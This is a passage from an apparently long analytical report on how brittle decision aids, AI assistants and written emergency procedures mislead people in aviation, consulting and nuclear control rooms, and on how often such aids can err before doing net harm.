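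Part of the objection is that explaining an error by overreliance is circular. An investigator says a pilot accepted the eastern route because he relied too much on the computer, but the only evidence that he relied too much is that he accepted the route. An explanation based on attention or memory is more useful because it predicts that a particular change to the screen will alter what people do, so it can be tested and found wrong.

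The labels are still useful because an airline comparing two aids needs to know how often dispatchers accept poor advice from each, and "overreliance" is a reasonable name for accepting it too often. Smith's position would also be somewhat weaker if the same people accepted poor advice from many unrelated aids, since that would suggest a stable personal trait. Four cases with one tool, only one of which included poor advice, could not reveal such a pattern.

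Calling an acceptance rate excessive also requires an agreed standard of good advice, which Case 4 lacked. A dispatcher who turns down the cheapest route may agree with every number on the screen but value the margin more highly.

### How often an aid can be wrong before it does net harm

An aid that gives bad advice now and then may still be worth having. Suppose it brings an average gain of g in each case inside its competence envelope and causes an average loss of h in each case outside it. If a share q of all cases falls outside, the average effect per case is

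(1 − q) × g − q × h

This reaches zero when q = g ÷ (g + h). Above that share, the aid does more harm than good.

It is easy to misjudge h, which is the extra loss the aid causes compared with what the same person would have done without it. In a hypothetical example, the aid saves $200 on an ordinary flight, and a poor route costs $20,000 in fuel, delay and diversions. In Case 3, 40% of pilots with the automatic suggestion chose the poor route, against 10% of those who sketched. If those rates were exact and held for every case outside the design, the aid would add 30 percentage points to the chance of a $20,000 loss, so h would be $6,000. The break-even share would then be 200 ÷ 6,200, or about 3.2%, roughly one flight in 31.

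The pilot experiment cannot establish the 30-point difference with any confidence. If the true difference is 15 points, h falls to $3,000 and the break-even share rises to about 6%, or one flight in 16. If there is no difference, the aid causes no loss in cases outside its envelope and is worth having however often they occur. People working alone also make expensive mistakes, and any that the aid prevents reduce h.

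A yearly average can also hide losses on the days when a dispatcher most wants help. In the $6,000 example, the aid gains $138 a flight if 1% of all flights fall outside the envelope. But if the share reaches 10% on days of volatile thunderstorms, the aid loses $420 a flight on those days. An airline can calculate the fuel it saves from its own records, but q is much harder to estimate because nothing labels a flight as outside the design when it happens.

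So far the example has counted only money. Suppose the poor advice also adds one chance in a million of a catastrophic accident to each case outside the envelope. If the airline values avoiding that accident at $1 billion, the added risk is equivalent to a $1,000 loss per case, and the break-even share falls from 3.2% to 2.8%. At $10 billion, the equivalent loss is $10,000 and the share falls to about 1.2%, or one flight in 81. Fuel records and weather data don't show which valuation is right, so somebody has to decide how much fuel is worth a given increase in risk before the two can be added together.

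Designers often avoid the sum by treating safety as a limit and minimising fuel within it. Dorneich and colleagues did this in their experiment plan, grading weather on four levels and telling participants that routes must not pass through levels 3 or 4. Such a rule is easier to apply than weighing risk against fuel, but it involves the same kind of judgement, because someone chose to draw the line between levels 2 and 3. It can also backfire, as the strictest weather limits did in Case 3.

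### Route suggestions in airline use

In *Aerospace America*, the science journalist Karen Kwon describes Flyways, a route-recommendation program from Airspace Intelligence that Alaska Airlines uses. The program gathers weather, traffic and other data that dispatchers used to collect from separate websites. It learned from past conditions and the routes that dispatchers chose in them. While a dispatcher is planning a flight, the program alerts them to possible improvements, such as a slightly different path that would pick up a better wind and save seven minutes.

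This timing differs from the automatic version of the pilot experiment, where a route was already on the map when the case loaded. A dispatcher who receives an alert halfway through planning has at least begun to form a view. It is unclear how developed that view would be, because Alaska's dispatchers typically had about 20 flights each to plan, and someone that busy could get into the habit of waiting for the alert. Other products make suggestions at different points. The Skywise planner is closer to the automatic version because it presents complete routes, but it offers several to choose from. Jeppesen's optimiser keeps working after the first plan, so a suggestion could also arrive after the dispatcher has settled on a route.

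The published results for Flyways come from the companies. Kwon reports that dispatchers accepted 32% of Flyways' suggestions during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. Alaska calculates that the program saved an average of 2.7 minutes per flight between January and September 2022 and avoided 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide. A researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation told Kwon that these figures were about what one would expect, though the reduction in fuel burned was not huge.

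Dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions, so they did not simply approve everything, but they may not have rejected the right ones. If 5 suggestions in every 100 were poor, the 32 accepted could include all 5 or none. To find out, the airline would have to grade the suggestions independently of the dispatchers' decisions.

Those decisions also feed back into the program. Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason when they dismiss a suggestion, and it learns from both acceptances and rejections. The developers filter some of the data so that the program does not just copy its users. But if a suggestion sways a dispatcher into accepting a poor route, the acceptance could enter the training data as a success, and the human check would then reinforce the mistake it was supposed to catch.

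The companies also rely on that check when dealing with regulators. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Airspace Intelligence, told Kwon that the software needs no additional FAA oversight because people stay in the loop and it only assists an existing process. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, gave further reasons for light scrutiny: route planning isn't mission-critical, and the FAA reviews the routes. Buckendorf's reasoning is a company's version of the "safety valve" argument, which is weaker if the software's suggestion changes the judgement of the person checking it.

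Kwon mentions no trial in which dispatchers received a deliberately poor suggestion. In 2002, Dorneich and colleagues planned an experiment that resembled such a trial in some respects. Each of 32 student or newly certified dispatchers would plan 12 flights, six with a Honeywell prototype that generated a route around the weather and six with a version in which the dispatcher modified stored routes by hand. Measurements would include fuel use, distance planned through hazardous weather, planning time, trust and the weather sources each dispatcher opened.

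Their design could not have answered the question about brittleness, though, because it varied the tool and the route but not the quality of the computer's advice. The automatic version also displayed hazardous areas on the route map, while people using the manual version had to find them on separate weather pages, so a difference in results could have come from either the suggestion or the display. A meteorologist drew the hazardous areas in advance, and the program planned routes around them. If the researchers scored safety against those same areas, the computed route would look safe even where the meteorologist had drawn a storm too small.

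Newer evidence has not filled the gap. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, a preprint by Akhtar, a licensed dispatcher in Doha, reviews research on AI tools for dispatch. Akhtar finds that developers have validated models for predicting delay and fuel mostly on historical data, and he finds little published evidence on how dispatchers use the predictions when they release a flight. He leaves open whether dispatchers treat an AI recommendation as one more source to weigh or begin to anchor their initial assessment on it, the effect that Smith, McCoy and Layton reported in 1997. He notes that comparisons are difficult because the systems are proprietary and differ between airlines.

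## Experiments on poor advice outside flight planning

Researchers in other fields have given wrong advice to technicians, pilots, consultants and crowdworkers. Their experiments help show whether the flight-planning result depends on maps and storms. The experiments also differ in how the advice came to be wrong, which matters as much as the field.

Some experimenters make an otherwise accurate aid report something false on trials chosen in advance. Others give a working aid a case that breaks one of its assumptions, as Layton and colleagues did with the storms in Case 3. Only the second method tests brittleness directly.

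A planted error looks random to the person receiving it because nothing else about the case is unusual. When an aid's assumption fails, the case itself usually shows signs of it, such as an unstable storm or a passenger in pain. An expert may recognise these signs, which could make the bad advice easier to catch. But the case may be new to the expert too, and the display may repeat the aid's assumption, as the forecast map did in Case 3. Nobody can say in advance whether such advice will be easier or harder to catch than a planted error, so results from planted errors are only indirect evidence about brittleness.

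### Technicians and a machine that asks the questions

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. According to *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), this kind of system displays a question, the technician supplies the reading, and the system selects the next question until it can identify a fault. Its designers assume that it can solve the problem alone, given correct data. Technicians who want to reason about the fault have to do so outside the dialogue.

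This arrangement proved very brittle once complications appeared. Woods and colleagues list novel situations, special conditions, mistakes in carrying out the machine's instructions, and bugs in the machine itself. Only some of these are gaps in the program's knowledge of the equipment. For example, if the technician touches the wrong terminal when the machine prompts for a voltage, the reading will be false even if the rules are perfect. The rules depend on correct data, so every later question builds on the error.

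A technician who passively follows the machine then keeps supplying readings while the diagnosis gets further from the fault. Technicians who steer the machine have their own idea of what might be wrong, notice when its questions stop making sense, and go back to repeat a measurement or try another line of enquiry. Roth and colleagues concluded that coping with the complications took knowledge and active participation, which the role of data gatherer did not allow for.

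The conclusion is plausible, but comparing passive technicians with active ones gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups. Technicians who question the machine may know the equipment better, and might have done well with any tool or none. The finding also describes the kinds of trouble that arose, but not how much worse the technicians did with the machine than they would have done without it, which an employer would need to know.

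Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, gives a reason for passivity that is separate from trust and anchoring. The user of such a machine is responsible for the outcome, but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's answer. If wrongly overriding it would have serious consequences, the user may never override it, whatever the circumstances. Users may also do the opposite and reject every answer. Woods and colleagues add that people can blame the user in hindsight for ignoring advice that proved right, for following advice that proved wrong, or for rightly doubting the machine but then failing to fix the problem alone.

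A person may follow advice without believing it, for fear of having to answer for ignoring it. The pilots in the flight-planning study faced no inquiry if they chose badly, so this fear can hardly have affected them much. It might be considerable at work, in which case laboratory results would understate how often people accept poor advice. Accountability could also have the opposite effect, since a dispatcher who has to answer for a flight may check a route more carefully than a volunteer would.

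Human advisers can cause similar trouble. Woods cites 1980 work by Alty and Coombs on consultations between people. In the unsatisfactory ones, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought it over and gave an answer with little explanation of how they had reached it. The expert system's dialogue is similar, which suggests that who controls the exchange matters whether the adviser is a person or a machine. Researchers later tried the reverse in blood banks, where the computer commented on the specialist's own solution.

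### Pilots and a fallible icing display

Harm from poor advice is much easier to measure when the experiment includes a group working without advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) included such a group in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and every pilot flew 20 simulated approaches on which the aircraft picked up ice. One group had no aid, another had a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, and the third had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do about it.

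Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can each cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite, so pilots need to know where the ice is. A pilot lowers the nose to recover a stalled wing and generally pulls it up to recover a stalled tailplane. A status display might show ice on the tail, while a command display might show an instruction to pull back. If either message is wrong, the pilot could make the stall worse, with little time to reconsider when close to the ground.

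Between approaches, Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the icing condition was familiar, when the ice began to form and whether the autopilot was on. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than pilots who had no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with command displays and when the icing was unfamiliar.

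The most important result is that pilots who received a wrong message did worse than the group that received none. The message apparently displaced judgement that they would otherwise have used, because if it had merely failed to help, they would have done about as well as the unaided group. The flight-planning experiment suggested the same failure of independence but had too few pilots to establish it. Here it appeared in a different task, with a different kind of advice and much less time to think.

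The displays probably had different effects because they leave different work to the pilot. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to choose a response, and can compare the report with how the aircraft is handling. With an instruction to pull back, the pilot has no response to choose and no claim about the aircraft to check. Sketching a route one leg at a time had a similar advantage in Case 1. This explanation is an inference, because the outcomes alone don't show what the icing pilots were thinking.

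Sarter and Schroeder recommend caution about commands. They say status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields such as space flight, medicine and process control, unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. That advice depends on how much faster or better a correct command is than a correct status message. In an invented example, a correct command gets the pilot to the right action 2 seconds sooner than a correct status message, while a wrong command delays the right action by 18 seconds more than a wrong status message. The two displays are equally good on average if the aid is wrong in 10% of encounters, and the command display is better below that rate. The recommendation holds at any error rate if correct commands bring no extra benefit, and at quite low error rates if a wrong command can cause a crash.

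With nine pilots per group, comparisons between displays could reliably detect only large differences. By our calculation, a simple two-group test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual standards of psychology. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, which made individual scores steadier but did not substitute for testing more pilots. The comparison between accurate and inaccurate advice is stronger because the same pilots experienced both.

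The errors in this experiment are weaker evidence about brittleness than the size of the harm might suggest. The aid was a smart icing system, which measures the effect of ice on performance and control in real time. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe the concept as treating the entire aircraft as an ice sensor. In service, such a system could err when its assumptions failed. For example, it might mistake tail damage for ice if both changed the handling in the same way. Sarter and Schroeder instead made accuracy one of their experimental conditions, so the advice was wrong when the experimental design required it.

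Their result for unfamiliar icing is more relevant here. Wrong advice did more harm when pilots knew less about the condition, presumably because they had less to check it against. Cases outside an aid's design will often be unfamiliar to its users too, since designers and users have learned from the same past events. A heart attack on board is an exception, since the crew may understand it well.

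### Consultants and a task beyond GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this sort with a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of writing. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work with or without the model GPT-4. On a set of realistic tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better answers.

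The researchers also chose one task intended to be beyond the model's ability, a business case in which the spreadsheet figures pointed to one answer but a careful reading of the interview notes led to another. About 84% of the consultants working alone answered correctly, and the rate was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

The model's mistakes in this experiment came from a limit on what it could do with the material, not from a schedule set by the researchers, so the experiment bears directly on brittleness. It also has an unaided group and far more participants than the aviation studies. The result agrees with the icing study, in which pilots' performance fell below baseline. But the researchers picked the task because they expected the model to fail at it, so the 19-point figure estimates the harm on that one task and doesn't measure how often consultants would meet such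 a task in a normal week. Most of the consultants could also do the task unaided. Advice from the same model could do less damage, or even help, on a task that nearly everyone gets wrong alone.

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, and later models can do many things that it could not. A task it failed may be routine now, so the experiment no longer shows where language models fail. Its evidence about people is less dated, because professionals still have to judge fluent answers that may be wrong. Repeating the experiment with the same task would test very little if a newer model got the answer right, so the researchers would need to find a task that the newer model fails, and name the model. Their participants would also have had years of experience with such tools, which might have taught them where to be suspicious or accustomed them to good answers.

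### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The main contrary evidence comes from predictions about people. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argue that most experiments on AI assistance give the computer an unrealistic advantage. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other, so the test cases resemble the training cases. In practice the cases may differ, as when a model trained on older defendants has to make predictions about younger ones.

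Liu and colleagues built that change into randomised experiments with crowdworkers. With two of the three datasets, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. With the third, they identified a person's profession from a short biography. Some cases resembled the model's training data, and others came from a group the model had not learned from. The experiments therefore directly test what happens when new cases don't follow the old pattern, and they use many cases instead of one trap.

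On familiar data, people with AI help did worse than the AI alone in all three datasets. On unfamiliar data the gap was smaller, and in predicting reoffending the assisted people occasionally did slightly better than the AI. They were also less likely to accept its wrong predictions on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, which counts against any claim that people simply follow an AI when the data is unfamiliar to it. In predicting professions, however, participants agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar data.

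The smaller gap does not show that people were protected. It compares the assisted person with the AI, and the AI got worse. Whether the person was protected depends on a different comparison, between the assisted person and the same person working alone. For a task with two possible answers, the accuracy of the person and AI together is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right, a is the share of its right answers that people accept, and b is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. In the invented example below, people accept 85% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, whichever kind of data they are looking at.

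| Invented example | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, correct | 80% | 60% |
| Person with AI, correct | 74% | 63% |
| Person alone, correct | 68% | 68% |
| Cases in which the person accepts a wrong answer | 14% | 28% |

People accept wrong answers in twice as many cases because the AI gives twice as many. The assisted person goes from scoring 6 points below the AI to 3 points above it, but gets no better at spotting its mistakes. The aid goes from improving scores by 6 points to lowering them by 5, compared with working alone.

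Greater wariness would help, but possibly not enough. If people accepted only 60% of the wrong answers on unfamiliar data, their accuracy would rise to 67%, still one point lower than without the aid. They would accept a wrong answer in 24% of cases, compared with 14% on familiar data. People can therefore reject a larger share of wrong predictions, as those predicting reoffending did, and still be less accurate with the aid than without it.

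A lower acceptance rate may also have two causes. Woods suggested describing a person who filters a machine's answers by two quantities: how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones, and how much evidence the person needs to reject one. If people reject more answers on unfamiliar data, both right and wrong, they have become more sceptical without becoming better judges. Liu and colleagues expected people to agree less often with correct predictions on unfamiliar data too. This scepticism is useful when the machine is often wrong, but it also leads people to reject good advice.

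Another part of the experiment is relevant to the technicians who steered their expert system. Liu and colleagues gave some participants interactive explanations, which let them change the facts of a case and see how the AI's prediction changed. These participants found the AI's help more useful but didn't perform better. When predicting reoffending, they were more likely to fixate on features such as age and race and less likely to identify the features that most influenced the model's predictions. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model.

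Altering the inputs to a prediction is a much less active role than directing a diagnosis, and crowdworkers have no training in judging defendants. But in this experiment the researchers decided who received the more active tool, so the active participants were not simply the more skilled ones. On this evidence, activity helps only if people use relevant knowledge, such as the technicians' knowledge of their equipment or the route-sketching pilots' knowledge of storms.

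### Planted errors and broken assumptions compared

The table sorts the experiments by where the bad advice came from and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Comparison | Direct test of brittleness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layton and colleagues | A planner that treated the forecast as certain | Pilots sketching routes without suggestions | Yes, in one case |
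| Roth and colleagues | Novel situations, mistaken readings and software bugs | Passive and active ways of working | Partly |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Errors that the researchers planted | Pilots with no aid | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | A task beyond GPT-4 | Consultants with no AI | Yes, in one task |
| Liu and colleagues | Cases unlike the training data | The AI alone | Yes, over many cases |

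The harm is clearest in the two experiments that included a group of professionals working unaided. Researchers planted the error in one experiment and a real limit of the model produced it in the other, but in both, people did worse with bad advice than with none. Bad advice can therefore do harm even when no assumption has been broken. Brittleness differs from other sources of bad advice because its errors cluster in the circumstances that break the assumption.

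Experiments that test brittleness directly have produced mixed results, partly because researchers chose the cases differently. For the storm and consulting problems, they deliberately looked for situations in which the aid would fail. The unfamiliar defendants were a whole group, and the model was still right about many of them. The average harm across such a group will be smaller than in cases chosen to make the aid fail, even if people respond to each wrong answer in the same way. The advice also took different forms. A yes-or-no prediction leaves the person to supply the reasoning, whereas a finished route or written business case appears to have most of it done already.

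All of these experiments test how people respond to advice they receive. CSET calls following a machine's wrong directions an error of commission, and contrasts it with an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A brittle aid can also cause errors of omission. For example, an icing system that doesn't recognise an unusual build-up of ice will show a normal display. A pilot who relies on the alert then has no advice to check, so a display that explains its advice more fully would not help.

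## Simulator and field studies of written procedures

A written procedure is also reliable only for a limited range of events, because its author had to assume which faults would occur, in what order, and which signs people would see by the time they reached each step. Some of the most detailed evidence of what people do when those assumptions fail comes from nuclear power, where operators must work through emergency procedures step by step.

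### Reactor crews and a disguised leak

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, gave control-room crews emergencies that their procedures did not fully cover. They used the training simulators of two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews from each, and analyzed 38 runs. In each crew of four or five, one member read the procedure aloud and directed the work, two operated the controls, and one or two served as shift supervisor and technical adviser. The researchers searched the video recordings for anything the crews did that no step called for, such as checking an extra gauge or debating whether an instruction made sense.

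Two scenarios began with water leaking from the reactor's high-pressure cooling system into the low-pressure system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. A relief valve sent the water into a tank inside the containment building. The tank burst, and radiation alarms sounded in the building. This looked like an ordinary pipe break inside containment, so the procedures led crews to the instructions for that accident.

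At the first plant, those instructions did not lead to the procedure for the real fault. One step required the crew to identify and isolate the leak, without explaining how. All 11 crews got out the piping diagrams, and ten thought of closing a valve that might stop the leak. Six decided to close it at once. Four held back, three of them because they had no written guidance for closing it. Eight crews ended with an explanation that fitted all the signs, two believed there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem.

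The second plant's instructions did include a step leading to the right procedure, but only if there was radiation in the neighbouring auxiliary building. The researchers timed the leak so that the radiation would usually appear after the crew had passed that step. Only one of the nine crews in the analysis found radiation when it reached the step. Six reached it too early, two never reached it, and the rules for using the procedures gave them no reason to go back. The instructions called for this check only once, much as the flight planner computed its route only once from the forecast.

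These crews had to notice the misfit for themselves. Five did so because pressure and humidity in containment had risen less than they should have, given how fast the reactor was losing water. All nine eventually found the problem in the heat-removal system. At least seven isolated the heat exchanger through which radioactive water was reaching another cooling system.

### Which crews did better

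At the first plant, five crews noticed an early alarm from the heat-removal system, and four of them identified the fault early. Six crews missed the alarm, and none of them identified the fault early. Four of those six found it only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, phoned with a strong clue. Luck probably played a part, because the alarm sounded up to 30 seconds before the reactor shut down in some runs and less than 10 seconds before in others, when it was easier to miss among the other alarms.

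Two crews had neither the alarm nor the phone call. One of them listed everything that could be feeding the burst tank and shut off a pump seal line to test its first idea. When the leak continued, the crew read back through the printed alarm log and found the alarm it had missed. The man directing this crew's work kept stopping to tell the others what he knew and ask what they thought. The other crew never found the fault.

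Five crews at this plant started with an implausible explanation, and three later replaced it with a better one. In all three, someone other than the person who proposed the first explanation suggested the better one. Three crews are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the earlier argument that a check works best when it is independent of what it checks. A colleague can provide an independent check only if information reaches them. In the crew that struggled most at the second plant, the shift supervisor saw that the tank had burst and never told the others.

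The researchers designed these emergencies to make crews improvise, so the results don't show how often a real emergency would require it. No crew faced the same fault without procedures, so the studies also can't show how much the procedures helped or hindered. An earlier, smaller exercise gives a hint. Roth and colleagues compared pairs of instructors with a diagnostic computer program on the same kind of leak. The program, which was not tied to the procedures, detected disturbances sooner, while the instructors did most of their diagnosing when the procedures left them time. Following the steps evidently took up attention, but it also gave the instructors a ready-made way to keep the reactor safe while they thought. The program didn't need this because it had no plant to run.

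### The same four sources of brittleness

The procedures failed in all four ways that Smith, McCoy and Layton listed for decision aids. The instructions did not cover the disguised leak at the first plant.

In one case, a plant lost the feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor. Once crews had restored the flow, the instructions returned them to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the flow off again. Most crews saw the problem and skipped the harmful steps. The procedures were based on guidelines whose developers had foreseen this kind of conflict but chose to keep them simple rather than write out every combination. The developers noted in a background document that operators would need to use some judgement.

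A crew could also get stuck in a loop between two procedures that each made sense. During one leak, pressure was rising slightly, so the first procedure sent the crew to a second one for cutting back the emergency water supply. The crew turned off all but one of the pumps, pressure fell, and the second procedure sent them back to the start of the first. They turned the pumps on again, pressure rose, and the cycle repeated and could have gone on indefinitely. The technical adviser realised that they needed to reach a third procedure, for cooling the reactor down. He suggested leaving the pump off so that pressure would be falling when they reached the step that depended on pressure, and they could continue past it. An outside expert later preferred a different solution, but it also meant disregarding the literal wording of a step.

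The last source, faulty implementation, was a wording error. A crew that correctly reported no high radiation in the steam lines would have had to switch to the procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube. One crew noticed that this switch was wrong and carried on with the supervisor's approval.

Computer-based procedures, in which software displays the steps and may check the plant's readings itself, could fix some of these problems. The software could keep watching for radiation after the crew had passed the relevant step, or warn crew members that they were repeating the same steps. But it could also follow a badly worded step more literally than a person would.

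One step that crews met at both plants shows the risk. To detect a break in the steam generators, crews had to check whether pressure in them was stable or increasing. Operators learn in training to count falling pressure as "stable" if their own cooling of the plant explains the fall. Twelve crews reached this step with pressure falling, and nine answered "stable" and moved on. A program that simply compared the latest reading with the previous one would have sent all 12 back to the beginning. Its designers could write in the exception only if they had thought of it. Roth and colleagues suggest displays that help operators work out what is happening in the plant and plan a response, which would still be useful when there were no more written steps to follow.

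### When two failures coincide

The feedwater emergencies also included a second fault. The procedure required crews to open a relief valve and then close it, but the valve stayed slightly open while its indicator read "closed". The procedure covered the loss of feedwater but gave no guidance on the leak.

To diagnose the leak, crews had to decide whether the falling pressure was more than their own cooling of the plant could explain. Most managed this. At the first plant, where feedwater never returned, they then had to choose whether to start the emergency water injection, which would make up for the leak but might delay the recovery of cooling. The only guidance was a caution that injection might be required "if conditions degrade". Most crews did not realise that the decision was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two risks. The majority let conditions get worse until they reached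 a more explicit criterion.

Cockpit checklists for emergencies and abnormal conditions can leave the same gap if each covers a single failure. Suppose a checklist for electrical smoke has the crew switch off a power supply, and a checklist for a hydraulic fault relies on a pump powered by that supply. Both may be correct, but neither includes guidance on which to do first or which steps to skip, so the pilots have to work that out while flying. Testing each checklist by itself, however thoroughly, would not reveal the conflict.

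### Two ways to fail with a procedure

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker distinguishes between failing by following a procedure that no longer fits and failing by departing from one that does. The control-room crews that waited for an explicit criterion while conditions worsened were close to the first kind of failure. At the second plant, two crews with a leaking valve departed from a step that fitted. They decided against the emergency injection it called for because they initially blamed the symptoms on their own cooling of the plant.

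Other crews had skipped the same step for the same reason and were right to, because they had no leak. Stricter compliance would have helped the two crews and hurt the rest. This is clear afterward, but an operator at the control panel can tell whether following or skipping the step would be a mistake only by diagnosing the plant.

*Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) reconstructs a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami that is harder to classify. As the Boeing 727 crossed the Florida panhandle, the dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms between Tampa Bay and Miami. He briefed the captain and recommended going east to the Atlantic coast and then south, ahead of the weather. The captain agreed, air traffic control approved, and the aircraft turned east.

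The next controller refused the new route because the east coast was too busy, and sent the flight back to its original route down the west coast. Controllers also slowed it to 180 knots, which increased its fuel use. The storms then closed Miami, and the crew had to circle. The captain told the dispatcher only then that the reroute had been refused. The possible diversion airports were either closed in by storms or on the far side of them, and the airline was not authorised to use Key West with that aircraft. Low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms in very heavy turbulence and landed at Miami with no serious injuries on board.

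The crew knew about the storms from the dispatcher's briefing and knew which alternate airports they could legally use. They did not have his wider view of the weather and could not know when Miami would close, so their turn back to the west coast is easier to see as the mistake in hindsight than it was at the time. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001) explain in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* that the controller had no access to data on the weather problem in southern Florida. The dispatcher understood the weather correctly, but he had about 30 other flights and thought he had dealt with this one.

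Even without hindsight, the crew can be criticized for not calling the dispatcher as soon as they lost the reroute, since the reason for the reroute still held. But the rule was to notify him of a "significant" deviation from the flight plan, and a crew returning to its original route might not consider that a deviation. The flight therefore involved both of Dekker's failures, because the crew went back to a plan that no longer suited the situation and didn't consult the dispatcher when that was still appropriate.

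An automatic alert to the dispatcher when a flight changes course might have prevented this. Smith and colleagues consider such an alert, but warn that dispatchers could come to depend on it and miss situations its designers had not anticipated. The hardest case to detect would be a crew that should change course but does not.

### Standard routes and the knowledge behind them

Dispatchers and traffic managers also use plans prepared in advance, such as predefined reroutes around areas of bad weather. In severe weather, the FAA's command centre holds teleconferences in which airlines can recommend avoidance routes, and the FAA then decides. Planners who use a predefined reroute assume that the weather will stay off it and that it has room for the extra aircraft. The reroute to Miami failed because it did not have enough room for them.

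The FAA also had preferred routes for ordinary days. Until 1992, its traffic managers generally told airlines which route to use. They knew where traffic would build up, but not what each route would cost the airline. A new procedure let airlines request a different route. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year, had about 75% approved, and estimated that it saved more than 13 million pounds of fuel. Because dispatchers and traffic managers had to talk, dispatchers also began to learn where the bottlenecks were.

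The process needed a lot of staff, and airlines found the FAA too cautious. From 1995, airlines could file the routes they wanted, within some limits, and the FAA would step in only if it saw a problem. This gave dispatchers authority without giving them the traffic managers' knowledge, and one dispatcher said it was "like shooting ducks in the dark".

Smith and colleagues measured the effect at one major airline over five months. They compared predicted and actual fuel use for 267 flights, counting each combination of airports, departure time and aircraft type as one flight. Of these, 94 regularly burned more than predicted, whereas chance alone would account for about 13 at the 5% threshold. For about a fifth of the 94, the excess was greater than the saving predicted for the new route. One morning flight from Dallas to Orange County, California, was predicted to burn 759 pounds less fuel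 than on the FAA's route. It burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted, or 254 pounds more than the FAA's route would have required.

These comparisons could have been misleading if the airline's fuel model was inaccurate for reasons unrelated to traffic, so the researchers had students follow individual flights from Los Angeles to Dallas. Dispatchers often filed a northern route, and when too many aircraft converged on it for the midday rush, controllers moved some of them to the FAA's southern route in mid-flight. This happened to 39% of the observed flights at the first departure time and 33% at the next. The switched flights at the first departure time used an average of 1,502 extra pounds of fuel, which turned a predicted saving of 3.5% over the southern route into a loss of 0.4%.

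A standard route can thus reflect knowledge that its users lack. The southern route looked wasteful to a dispatcher comparing distances and winds, and it was wasteful on days when the northern one had room, but a dispatcher who departed from it could not tell which days those were. Smith, McCoy and colleagues (1996), in *Human-Centered Technologies and Procedures for Future Air Traffic Management*, describe a similar case in which an airline began sending flights from southern Florida to Minneapolis by a route that crossed the departure lanes of Chicago O'Hare. Controllers could not handle the crossing traffic, so they refused the route or diverted the flights once airborne.

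Feedback after each flight would let dispatchers learn which routes work. In April 1998, an airline filed the same route 21 times for a morning flight from Chicago to Atlanta. On average, the flight burned 20% more fuel than the uncorrected estimate, and 43% of the time it had to circle before landing. Smith and colleagues propose software that would show airlines such patterns and let them discuss the causes with traffic managers. For decisions close to departure, they suggest that a dispatcher approve several routes beforehand and let the traffic manager, who has the latest information on congestion, choose among them. The routes are still planned in advance, so this works only if one of them is good enough.

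### Routine adjustments by dispatchers

Most departures from plan are much smaller than these. In the airline offices that Munro and Mogford observed, dispatchers expected the figures behind a flight plan to change and adjusted for it early. One dispatcher calculated that a flight needed 270 pounds of fuel for taxiing out and entered 300. He rounded up the flight's other fuel quantities too, and dispatchers often rounded up the total. Some kept track of how much extra fuel particular captains asked for and included it from the start.

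Another dispatcher kept having to redo his fuel calculation minutes before one regular departure. He phoned the airport and learned that a commuter flight arrived shortly beforehand, and that gate staff were letting its passengers board until the door closed. He worked out the average extra weight, which the airline's official estimate missed, and began adding it to his first estimate for that flight.

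These habits widen the range of events a plan can handle, but the extra fuel takes up capacity the airline could sell. On a flight close to its weight limit, a dispatcher also has to remember how much of the margin is already used up. Researchers can observe how dispatchers protect their plans, but without a comparison they can't tell how many of these margins prevented trouble and how many only used extra fuel.

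The margins also depend on workload. One dispatcher told the researchers, "The more flights you give me to work, the more conservative I become," and explained that more flights left less time to consider the risks of each. Another said that if he could not consider everything, he could at least add fuel.

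## Deployed planning systems and the return to manual work

Dispatchers can absorb small surprises with extra fuel. In a larger disruption, they may have to set the software aside and do its work themselves. Designers often count on this manual fallback as the last protection against a brittle system. People tried it across a whole country in one aviation failure and across a whole airline in another.

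### The flight plan that stopped UK processing

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris reached NATS, the company that controls aircraft crossing UK airspace. Within about 20 seconds, NATS could no longer process any flight plans automatically. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to confusion over the letters DVL.

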